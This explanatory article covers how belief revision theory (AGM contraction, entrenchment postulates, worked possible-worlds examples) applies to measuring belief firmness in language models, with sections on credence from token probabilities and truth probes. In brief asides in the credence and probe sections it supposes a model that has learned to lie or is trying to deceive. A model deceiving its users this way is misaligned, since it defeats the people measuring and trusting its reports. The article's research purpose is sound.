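# Measuring how firmly language models hold their beliefs, using belief revision and entrenchment

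## How belief revision theory represents the firmness of a belief

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic and formal epistemology that studies how an agent should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them, or when the grounds for one of them turn out to be bad. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it with people and databases in mind. It can also apply to a language model, once we define what counts as a belief of the model. One workable definition is a statement that the model treats as true by a stated criterion. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs as people do.

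How firmly a model believes something can mean three things. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to a statement on its own. Resistance to pressure is the model's tendency to repeat its answer when a user disputes it. Belief revision theory concerns the third, entrenchment, which is the priority the model would give to keeping the statement if it could not keep all its beliefs.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* shows that two people can be equally confident in a belief that is more entrenched for one of them than for the other. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Suppose, in addition, that each is 95 per cent confident of the party's support and 91 per cent confident of Ms Smith's vote. Both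 then learn that the party will not support the proposal. Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, because his belief about her vote did not depend on the party's support. Bob now believes that she won't, because he had expected her to vote with her party. Their initial beliefs and percentages were the same, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them.

The standard version of the theory dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give it the name AGM. Alchourrón and Makinson had been working on changes to legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences. Computer scientists had already met much the same problem, since a program that stores facts needs a way to remove one along with everything it had inferred from it. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 did this by recording the reasons for each stored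 belief. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) trace both lines of work and still regard AGM as the predominant framework, though they list many complaints about it.

### Belief sets and three ways to change them

In the AGM model, beliefs are sentences of a formal language. Letters such as p and q stand for statements, and the language writes ¬p for "not p", p ∧ q for "p and q", p ∨ q for "p or q", and p → q for "if p then q". The notation p ⊢ q means that q follows logically from p, and ⊢ p means that p is a logical truth. For any set A of sentences, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A. A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). An agent whose belief set contains p therefore also believes p ∨ r for every sentence r, a consequence that critics have objected to.

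There are three operations on a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. Formally K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), and if K already contained ¬p the result is inconsistent.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, and whatever else must go with it, without adding anything new.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, illustrates contraction with a prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty because he confessed, and then discovers that the confession had been extorted. She contracts by "he is guilty", so she stops believing he is guilty without coming to believe he is innocent. Revising by "he is not guilty" would make her believe he is innocent.

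Almeida and Casals illustrate revision with an adapted example in which a person believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. These beliefs imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns that it is in Brazil and must give up one of the three beliefs. Logic alone does not determine which one, because dropping any of them restores consistency. The choice therefore depends on something about the agent, and an entrenchment ordering is one way to represent it.

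Two equations tie contraction and revision together. The Levi identity builds a revision out of a contraction and an expansion:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, the agent makes room by giving up ¬p and then adds p. The Harper identity goes the other way:

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p)

Under the Harper identity, an agent gives up p by working out what it would believe on learning that p is false, and keeping only the old beliefs that would remain. Revision and contraction can therefore be defined in terms of each other. Bonanno uses the Harper identity to give a condition that is closer to a question one could ask. A belief q survives the loss of p exactly when the agent believes q now and also believes that if p were false, q would be true. An experimenter can ask an agent what would be true if p were false, but can hardly make it forget p and see which beliefs remain.

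Answers to such if-questions describe how the agent would revise its beliefs, so we cannot simply add them to K as further beliefs. Bonanno recounts Gärdenfors's proof that if a belief set contains the conditional "if p, then q" exactly when revising by p would yield q, then only trivial revision operations are possible. Researchers have proposed various ways to avoid this result. When measuring beliefs, the safest approach is to list what the agent believes separately from what it would believe after a given revision.

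AGM contraction must satisfy eight postulates. Six are basic. The result of giving up p must be logically closed; it must contain nothing that was not in K; it must not contain p, unless p is a logical truth; it must equal K if the agent did not believe p; it must be the same for logically equivalent statements; and adding p back must restore everything in K (recovery). The other two concern conjunctions. Any belief that is kept when p is given up, and also kept when q is given up, must be kept when p ∧ q is given up. If giving up p ∧ q removes p, then every belief that is kept must also be kept when p alone is given up. Revision has a parallel list of postulates. Many different contraction operations on the same belief set satisfy all eight, so Abe and Bob can both be rational.

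### The five postulates of entrenchment

Gärdenfors, and then Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1988, proposed that a ranking of statements by entrenchment should determine which ones to give up. In this ranking, p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means that q is more entrenched than p. The ranking must satisfy five postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
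| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | Comparisons carry over along a chain |
| Dominance | If p ⊢ q, then p ≤ q | A statement is never more entrenched than what follows from it |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part (given dominance) |
| Minimality | If K is consistent: p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | All statements that the agent does not believe share the bottom place |
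| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then ⊢ p | Only logical truths stand at the top |

The case for transitivity is that without it the agent may be unable to choose which statement to give up. Suppose it held p less firmly than q, q less firmly than r, and r less firmly than p. If it then learned that the three cannot all be true, none of them would be the least entrenched.

Dominance holds because giving up an entailed belief also means giving up any belief that entails it. "George is a mass murderer" entails "George is a criminal", so an agent that stops believing George is a criminal must also stop believing he is a mass murderer, or the first belief would follow again. The agent can, however, stop believing he is a mass murderer and still believe he is a criminal. Losing the entailed belief is therefore never the smaller loss. The postulate limits Gärdenfors's starting idea that agents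 should hold on to whatever has the most explanatory power and so prefer natural laws to single facts. The law that all copper conducts electricity entails that this piece of copper does, so by dominance the law cannot be more entrenched than that instance. It can still be more entrenched than a fact it does not entail, such as somebody's report of a meter reading.

Conjunctiveness requires a conjunction to be at least as entrenched as its less entrenched part, because an agent that gives up p ∧ q must give up p or q, and need only give up the less entrenched of the two. By dominance, p ∧ q is also no more entrenched than either part, since it entails both. Together, the two postulates make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

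Minimality puts every statement the agent does not believe at the bottom of the ranking, because the agent loses nothing by "giving up" such a statement. One can also recover the belief set from the ranking. In *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Booth defines the belief set as all statements more entrenched than a contradiction, and treats the ranking by itself as the agent's whole state of belief. At least one of p and ¬p is always at the bottom, because their conjunction is a contradiction, which entails everything and so has the lowest place. A conjunction is level with its less entrenched part, so that part must be at the bottom too. If the agent has no opinion on p, both p and ¬p are there.

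Under maximality, an agent holds only logical truths most firmly, because they follow from any set of beliefs, even an empty one, and so cannot be lost. This is perhaps the least realistic of the five postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions doubts about the matching postulate for contraction, since an agent may also refuse to withdraw some statements that are not logical truths. Theorists have built operations that allow this.

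The first three postulates imply that any two statements are comparable, although this is not itself a postulate. Take any p and q. By conjunctiveness, either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). Suppose p ≤ (p ∧ q). Since p ∧ q entails q, dominance gives (p ∧ q) ≤ q, and transitivity gives p ≤ q. If instead q ≤ (p ∧ q), the same argument with p and q exchanged gives q ≤ p. So the ranking is complete, though it may contain ties. Anyone who finds completeness implausible has to reject at least one of these three postulates, even though each seems harmless on its own.

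### From an ordering to a contraction and back

Given an entrenchment ordering, one rule fixes what the agent keeps when it gives up p:

q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < (p ∨ q) or ⊢ p

Given a contraction operation, another rule recovers the ordering:

p ≤ q if and only if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q) or ⊢ (p ∧ q)

The most important rule for measurement is the one for recovering the entrenchment ordering. When an agent has to give up p ∧ q, we can compare the two beliefs by checking whether it still believes p. If it does, it must have given up q, so p was more entrenched than q. If it no longer believes p, then p was at most as entrenched as q, and if it has given up both, they were equally entrenched. In a retraction query, researchers try to apply this rule by telling a model that two of its beliefs cannot both be true and asking what it still believes.

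The contraction rule compares the entrenchment of p with that of p ∨ q, not with that of q as one might expect. Intuitively, this is because p ∨ q is equivalent to "if not p, then q", so q remains after p is given up when the agent holds this conditional more firmly than p. The rule can also be derived from recovery, which requires that adding p back to K ÷ p restore q. K ÷ p must therefore contain p → q. Since q is equivalent to the conjunction of p ∨ q and p → q, q is kept exactly when p ∨ q is kept. And since p is equivalent to p ∧ (p ∨ q), giving up p is the same as giving up that conjunction. By the rule for recovering the ordering, p ∨ q is then kept exactly when it is more entrenched than p.

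Two inequalities now express the difference between Abe and Bob. Let p be "the party will support the proposal" and q be "Ms Smith will vote for it". For Abe, p < (p ∨ q), so he keeps q when he gives up p. For Bob, p < (p ∨ ¬q), meaning he is surer that Ms Smith will not vote for the proposal without the party's support than that the party will support it. Nobody can satisfy both inequalities, because the conjunction of p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q is equivalent to p, so conjunctiveness requires at least one of them to be level with p. A third person could have both level with p, and on giving up p would have no opinion about how Ms Smith will vote.

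Gärdenfors's representation theorem, as Bonanno states it, says that if a relation satisfies the five entrenchment postulates, the contraction defined from it satisfies all eight AGM postulates, and that if a contraction satisfies those eight, the relation defined from it satisfies the five. A version with total preorders, which are complete rankings that allow ties, is still the starting point for new work such as *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025), which extends contraction to several beliefs at once.

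If an agent's choices about what to give up satisfy the eight postulates, the theorem guarantees that some entrenchment ordering reproduces all of them. If the choices break any postulate, no ordering reproduces them all by these rules, so a table of firmness scores for that agent does not describe how it gives things up. The theorem does not supply any particular agent's ordering, and Almeida and Casals complain that the AGM literature offers limited guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts.

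The weak point in the derivation is recovery. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) notes that recovery justifies the comparison with p ∨ q, but recovery has well-known counterexamples. In one, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he gives up the belief that she had a child. Later a reliable source tells him that she did. Under recovery, he would also regain the belief that she had a son and a daughter, though his only evidence for either was the novel.

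One can drop recovery by using a simpler rule, under which q survives the loss of p exactly when p < q. Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza, in *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, give both rules and report that the simpler one satisfies every contraction postulate except recovery. But the simpler rule has a serious drawback. A scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under this rule, she can't give up the more entrenched belief without also losing the less entrenched one. Almeida and Casals find no widely accepted replacement for recovery. Bonanno defends recovery on his own reading, in which giving up p amounts to also entertaining the supposition that p is false, so withdrawing the supposition restores the old beliefs.

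The dispute over the two rules does not affect comparisons between two beliefs. When the agent gives up p ∧ q, the AGM rule keeps p if p ∧ q is less entrenched than (p ∧ q) ∨ p, which is equivalent to p. The simpler rule keeps p if p ∧ q is less entrenched than p, which is the same condition. A question that sets p against q therefore yields the same ordering whichever rule is right. The rules differ when the experimenter removes one belief and checks which others remain.

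### A worked example with four possible worlds

Possible worlds represent firmness more compactly than long lists of comparisons between sentences. A possible world makes every statement of the language either true or false. Each world is ranked by how implausible the agent finds it, with 0 for worlds that fit everything the agent believes. The firmness of a statement is the rank of the least implausible world in which it is false. *Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* (2008) describes this in terms of distance, with a statement being more entrenched the farther one has to move from the agent's beliefs before it fails. Booth shows that, for a language with finitely many basic statements, a relation is an entrenchment ordering exactly when some such ranking of worlds generates it.

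Two basic statements, p and q, give four possible worlds. Suppose an agent assigns rank 0 to the world where both are true, rank 1 to the world where only p is true, rank 2 to the world where only q is true, and rank 3 to the world where neither is true. The statement q is false at ranks 1 and 3, so its firmness is 1, the lower of the two. Similarly, p is false at ranks 2 and 3, so its firmness is 2. The conjunction p ∧ q is false at ranks 1, 2 and 3, so its firmness is 1. The disjunction p ∨ q is false only at rank 3, so its firmness is 3. Up to logical equivalence, this language has sixteen statements, and the agent believes eight of them.

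| Firmness | Statements that the agent believes |
|---|---|
| 1 | q; p ∧ q; p → q; "p if and only if q" |
| 2 | p; q → p |
| 3 | p ∨ q |
| Top | Logical truths |

The other eight, including ¬p and ¬q, are false in the world at rank 0 and have firmness 0. A conjunction is as firm as its weaker part, so p ∧ q has the same firmness as q. A disjunction can be firmer than both its parts, as p ∨ q is here, and the firmness of the parts does not determine how much firmer.

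Now the agent learns that p and q are not both true, which rules out the world at rank 0. The least implausible of the three remaining worlds is the one where only p is true, so the agent keeps p and comes to believe that q is false. The contraction rule and the Levi identity give the same result. The agent first gives up p ∧ q. It keeps p, because p has entrenchment 2 and p ∧ q has only 1, and it loses q, because q is no more entrenched than p ∧ q. It now has no opinion on q. It then adds the new information that p and q are not both true, and infers from p that q is false.

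Suppose instead that the agent learns that p is false. The least implausible world left is the one at rank 2, where only q is true, and so the agent keeps q. It may seem strange that the less entrenched belief outlives the more entrenched one. But nothing set the two against each other. The news concerned p, and the agent holds "if not p, then q" at firmness 3. (Under the simpler rule without recovery q would have gone too, since q has firmness 1 and p has 2.)

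This agent reacts as Abe did. Bob's ranking is the same except that the two most implausible worlds are swapped, so "neither true" has rank 2 and "only q true" has rank 3. When Bob learns that p is false, he moves to the world where neither is true and gives up q. Yet the firmness of his basic beliefs is unchanged, at 2 for p and 1 for q, and p ∧ q also stays at 1. The differences are that p ∨ q has firmness 2 instead of 3, and q → p has firmness 3 instead of 2. An experimenter who asked both men only which of p and q they would sooner give up would get the same answer from each. Comparisons among basic beliefs therefore give only part of the ordering, and the rest determines how losing one belief affects another.

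Only the order of the ranks matters. Replacing 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 0, 5, 6 and 100 leaves every comparison unchanged. In Booth's construction, infinitely many sequences of worlds generate the same ordering, because inserting empty levels has no effect. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, a numerical relative of the AGM model, does give meaning to the distances between ranks.

### Why entrenchment is not probability

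The ordering generally differs from a ranking by how probable the agent finds each statement, because conjunctiveness requires p ∧ q to rank level with the lower-ranked of p and q. If two independent statements each have probability 0.9, their conjunction has probability 0.81, which is below both. With ten such statements, the probability of the conjunction falls to about 0.35. A ranking by probability satisfies conjunctiveness for a given pair only if the truth of the less probable statement makes the other practically certain.

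The same arithmetic is a problem for defining belief as high probability. If the threshold is 0.85, an agent can believe p and q, each with probability 0.9, without believing p ∧ q. Its beliefs then don't form a belief set, because p ∧ q follows from them but is missing.

Probability also satisfies transitivity and dominance. If p entails q, then q is at least as probable as p. A model's answers can therefore pass every test of dominance even if the model is only estimating probabilities. Conjunctions and negations can help distinguish probability estimates from entrenchment. Lowering the probability of p raises that of ¬p, because the two sum to one, but in an entrenchment ordering a believed p can move up or down while ¬p stays at the bottom.

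Georgatos (1998), in *To Preference via Entrenchment*, groups entrenchment with older orderings that respect conjunction but are not functions of the truth values of a sentence's parts. His examples come from Shackle, Levi, Cohen, Shafer, Spohn, and Dubois and Prade. He credits Gärdenfors and Makinson with showing exactly which form of defeasible inference such complete orderings characterise.

A probabilist may reply that the case of Abe and Bob needs no new concept, because the probabilities of all four worlds already contain the difference. The following numbers fit the story.

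| World | Abe's rank | Abe's probability | Bob's rank | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only p true | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Only q true | 2 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Neither true | 3 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 |

Abe and Bob both give p a probability of 0.95 and q a probability of 0.91. Given that p is false, Abe's probability for q is 0.04 out of 0.05, or 0.8, and Bob's is 0.01 out of 0.05, or 0.2. The reply correctly shows that conditional probabilities include something that confidence, which is only the probability of each statement taken alone, leaves out. Graded belief stability builds on conditional probabilities of this kind. It measures the share of a model's other statements under which a belief stays probable enough to count as believed. The reply does not show that probability can serve as entrenchment, however, because a conjunction is as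 entrenched as its less entrenched part, while Abe's probability for "p and q" is 0.87, lower than his probability for either p or q.

Entrenchment also differs from resistance to pressure because in AGM revision the agent always accepts new information, and the entrenchment ordering only determines which existing beliefs it gives up as a result. Critics have long objected to this assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes alternatives such as credibility-limited revision, in which an agent accepts some inputs and ignores others. When a user tells a model that its answer is wrong, whether the model accepts the correction depends on how credible it considers the user as well as on how it holds the belief. A model could repeat an answer through ten rounds of objection and still give up that belief first once it accepted that it had to give something up.

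### Objections to the idealisation, and replies

No physical agent has a logically closed belief set, because the set would be infinite and the agent would have to recognize every consequence of its beliefs. Almeida and Casals add that closure erases the difference between beliefs the agent arrived at directly and those that merely follow from others, and that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. The objection matters in practice for language models, since a model may affirm both p and that p implies q, and then deny q.

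Isaac Levi interprets a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to believing every theorem, but does not actually believe them all. This interpretation preserves the mathematics but makes measurement harder, because answers to questions are evidence of what the agent actually believes. When a model ranks a statement above one of its consequences, Levi's interpretation lets the experimenter treat the answer as a lapse from an underlying ordering, but it could equally be a sign that there is no ordering. The theory does not determine which explanation is right, so the experimenter has to examine how frequent and systematic such answers are.

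A more concrete reply is to give up closure. A belief base is a set of sentences, usually finite, that the agent holds in their own right, and the agent's other beliefs are derived from these. Somebody who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* must also accept that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, but they hold the second belief only because of the first and lose it if they give up the first. The original version of the Abe and Bob example uses bases. Abe's contains p and q, Bob's contains p and "p if and only if q", and the two bases have the same consequences. Bases suit measurement because a model can only be asked about a finite list of statements.

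Mary-Anne Williams showed how to rank such a list, and Lau and colleagues use her method in a program that learns which web pages a reader wants. Each statement on the list receives a number, and the statements with higher numbers must not jointly imply it. A statement not on the list receives the largest number j such that the listed statements at j or above imply it. If p is listed at 2 and q at 1, the conjunction p ∧ q receives 1, as conjunctiveness requires. The disjunctions p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q both receive 2, because p implies each of them. This ranking represents the third person, who has no opinion on q after losing p, rather than Abe or Bob. To represent Abe, an experimenter has to list p ∨ q separately, at 3. The method gives every unlisted statement the lowest value that the listed statements allow, so an experimenter who leaves out the disjunctions assumes that they have those lowest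 values.

Almeida and Casals cite Hans Rott for a different objection, this one to requiring a complete ordering. He argues that complete and transitive rankings can misrepresent how a belief's importance varies with context, and may miss nonlinear hierarchies. Hardly anything the scholar could learn would force her to choose between her belief about her car and her belief about *The Tempest*, so it is hard to say what would make one more entrenched than the other.

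Completeness follows from transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness, so dropping it requires weakening one of them. Georgatos weakens conjunctiveness. His partial entrenchment requires only that if r ≤ p and r ≤ q, then r ≤ (p ∧ q), which allows p and q to be incomparable. He credits Lindström and Rabinowicz with the first proposal to drop completeness. They had treated revision as a relation instead of a function, so that revising a belief set by a given piece of information may have several equally reasonable outcomes. Georgatos takes the cautious view that the agent should conclude only what all the outcomes have in common.

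Unlike a complete ordering, a partial ordering can leave two beliefs, p and q, incomparable rather than tied. If they are tied in a complete ordering, an agent that gives up their conjunction gives up both. If they are incomparable, there may be one acceptable outcome in which the agent keeps p and another in which it keeps q. A language model that keeps p in some runs and q in others resembles the incomparable case more closely than the tie, but a model with a definite ordering and some randomness in its sampling could produce the same results. A complete ordering is easier to refute because it implies a definite result for every pair of beliefs, whereas almost any disagreement between runs can be reconciled with a partial ordering by treating the pair as incomparable.

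## Establishing what the model believes before measuring how firmly

Minimality puts every statement that an agent does not believe at the bottom of the ordering, so an experimenter has to check which statements the model believes before ranking them. If an experimenter takes fifty statements and asks a model, pair by pair, which it would sooner give up, the model will probably answer every time. But if it never believed ten of the fifty, those ten will lose most of their comparisons and appear as its weakest beliefs. Challenge tests have the same problem, because a model with no opinion may change its answer as easily as one with a weak belief.

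The experimenter also needs to know what the model believes to interpret how it responds to new information. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, make this point about model editing, which tries to change a single fact in a trained model, usually by adjusting its weights, so that a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" gets a new completion. Two agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, but Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had taken a model's background beliefs into account. Without knowing those beliefs, an experimenter may not be able to tell whether a surprising conclusion is a failure of revision or a reasonable inference from a belief that nobody had asked about.

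### Output probabilities, stated answers and probes

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An experimenter can therefore enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of "True". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives this example and describes two other methods, which use the model's stated answers. One is to ask the model how confident it is and accept its reply, such as "75%", as its confidence. The other is to ask it 100 times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher", the model's confidence is about 95 per cent.

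A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes as input the model's activations instead of its output. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a sentence. The experimenter trains the probe on sentences known to be true or false and then applies it to new ones.

Each source of evidence depends on an assumption. Reading output probabilities assumes that a probability about how text continues is also a probability about the world. Asking for a number assumes that the model can report its own state, but *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) finds that models have limited verbal access to what drives their choices. Even accurate percentages might come from imitating a person who gives accurate percentages. Counting repeated answers avoids self-report, but it assumes that the spread of answers reflects uncertainty,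 and the spread also depends on how much randomness the experimenter allows in sampling. Using a probe assumes that the feature separating true from false training sentences is the model's representation of truth, not something that merely coincides with truth in those sentences.

A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can also disagree. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that is 80 per cent confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It could give the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80 per cent, in which case its words alone would make it look certain. Or it could write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 100 per cent, in which case its token probabilities alone would make it look certain. Hase and colleagues do not know which of the two reflects a model's real uncertainty. They suspect that this changes with training,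 since training on human ratings encourages models to put their uncertainty into words, or not to express it at all, and on some benchmarks it has made the raw probabilities less accurate. Mondal, Dolamic and Bovet (2024) found a significant difference between the answers models stated and the beliefs implied by their next-token predictions.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) found more encouraging evidence about stated probabilities in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from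 some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, and the stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the inferred number. Weaker models did much worse. Because all 16 answers were outputs that the model wrote, the result shows that a capable model's stated probabilities agree with its decisions, but not whether either agrees with its token probabilities.

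Smolin and Wilder also found that some weaker models seemed to base all their answers on one underlying number but to scale it differently for each type of question. A reading of 0.8 may therefore mean different things for different types of question, so an experimenter should use one type throughout. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing a model's size does not by itself make its beliefs more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics does.

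### A definition of credence from token probabilities

Credence is the philosophers' word for strength of belief, expressed as a probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define it for a language model using token probabilities alone. They start with the probability that the model continues with "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?". This is too low, because the model might also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all such replies to get an assent probability, as(p). The result is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree, for instance that an AI model cannot discuss the matter. They therefore work out a dissent probability, ds(p), from "no", "never" and the like, and define credence as a ratio:

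cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "yes" has probability 0.45, other ways of agreeing 0.15, "no" 0.10, other ways of disagreeing 0.05, and evasive replies the remaining 0.25. Then as(p) is 0.60, ds(p) is 0.15, and the credence is 0.60 out of 0.75, or 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that for practical purposes it may be enough to count only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.45 out of 0.55, or 0.82.

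The definition of credence leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because including them would undermine any test of whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence. For a similar reason, the definition does not force the credences of p and ¬p to add up to one, so that a model's assent to both is visible in the numbers.

The ratio hides how often the model answers "yes" or "no" at all. If "yes" has probability 0.015 and "no" 0.005, the credence is 0.75, although the model would almost always reply with something else. An experimenter should therefore record the sum as(p) + ds(p) alongside the credence. Hofweber and colleagues warn that their method measures only what a model's answers reveal, and would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

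They add that the closer a credence is to 1, the harder the belief is to give up when it faces new evidence or conflicts with other beliefs. This treats confidence as entrenchment, but the case of Abe and Bob shows that the two can differ. Credence can be used to sort statements into those the model believes and those it does not, but ranking those beliefs by firmness requires a separate measurement.

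### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues argue that some language models, like toasters, are not subject to standards of rationality, while others are, and that the difference lies in what their internal states are for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, though the content is just as false. During pre-training, developers train a language model to predict how text continues, and at that stage its internal states are good or bad only according to how well they help with prediction. The model might build an accurate picture of the world because that helps, but a simpler, false picture would be no worse if it predicted the text equally well. On this argument, a model with no further training has no beliefs, and there is no reason to demand that it be consistent,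 since the text it learned from contradicts itself.

Most models people use have had further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, being true becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Those states can then be beliefs, and two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, as their function requires. The same might hold for a model that receives camera images, or one whose developers chose its training text for being true.

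For credences they rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce scores an agent by adding up the squared distances between its credences and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.6 in ¬p. Its score is 0.40 if p is true and 0.80 if p is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. Joyce showed that credences that break the rules of probability can always be improved in this way, so an agent that aims at the truth has a reason to obey those rules.

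The weakest step in the argument is the one from human ratings to truth, since raters reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. They also think RLHF is what can give a model beliefs, but RLHF may move uncertainty out of the token probabilities from which they compute credence. Their measure may therefore be least reliable for the models that, by their definition, are most likely to have beliefs.

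Inconsistent answers from an RLHF-trained model are also hard to interpret because they could reflect either a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of contradictory training text. Telling these apart requires controlling the text, which Hase and colleagues did by training a model from scratch on sentences generated partly from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They built dependencies into the text, such as one between where people studied and what they do for a living, and could then calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same text and one new fact. When they edited the fact into the model, its probabilities for related facts consistently diverged from the ideal ones. Hofweber and colleagues, describing the same project, report that the model's probabilities did follow the degree of incoherence in its training text. The model was therefore better at learning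 from the text than at updating related probabilities after an edit. However, an edit changes the weights from outside, so it may be a poor guide to how a model responds to new information in a conversation.

### Four criteria for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model. Economists find out what people believe by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four. They trained linear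 probes on the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers, and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

| Criterion | What it requires of the representation | Result in Mendozza and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about facts the model should know | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | It respects logic or the rules of probability, covers compound sentences, and survives rewording | Moderate across models |
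| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | Consistent across subjects when the training data are diverse |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |

No single criterion is enough to establish what a model believes. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had been highly accurate on datasets without negations, which contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in sentences without negation.

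Coherence alone can't show that a probe has found a model's beliefs, because many other properties are coherent too. "Most Westerners believe this" behaves much like truth under negation, and a probe trained only for coherence might find that instead. On uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false differed even between positive and negative sentences about cities. To test whether the model uses a representation, an experimenter alters it and checks whether the model's answers get worse. Interpreting the result requires knowing something about what the model is trying to do, because a model trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs.

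Mendozza and Søgaard's results are encouraging, especially for single attention heads, and the steering experiments indicate that probes can find information the model uses. But moderate coherence makes entrenchment harder to measure, because dominance and conjunctiveness concern how a statement relates to its consequences and to conjunctions. A probe might sort simple statements well and still be unreliable on compound ones. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues add, in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, that work on truth probes often relies on unrealistic synthetic sentences, which limits how far the results carry over to text the model itself has written. A probe that only separates true from false also can't correctly classify a statement on which the model has no opinion, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) add a third class in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*.

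### If these states are not beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the claim, made by some critics, that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that prediction is the model's goal, and that tracking the truth could be a means to it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in some matters because it helps. This argument shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does.

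Hase and colleagues discuss a more troublesome objection, that a language model may simulate many agents. It learned from text by countless authors, so it may express one author's beliefs in one context and another's in the next, without having any of its own. Or it may be more like a database, whose contradictions are the fault of the people who filled it. RLHF pushes models towards communicating as a single truthful agent, but Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows how far. Keeling and Street add that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to detect them.

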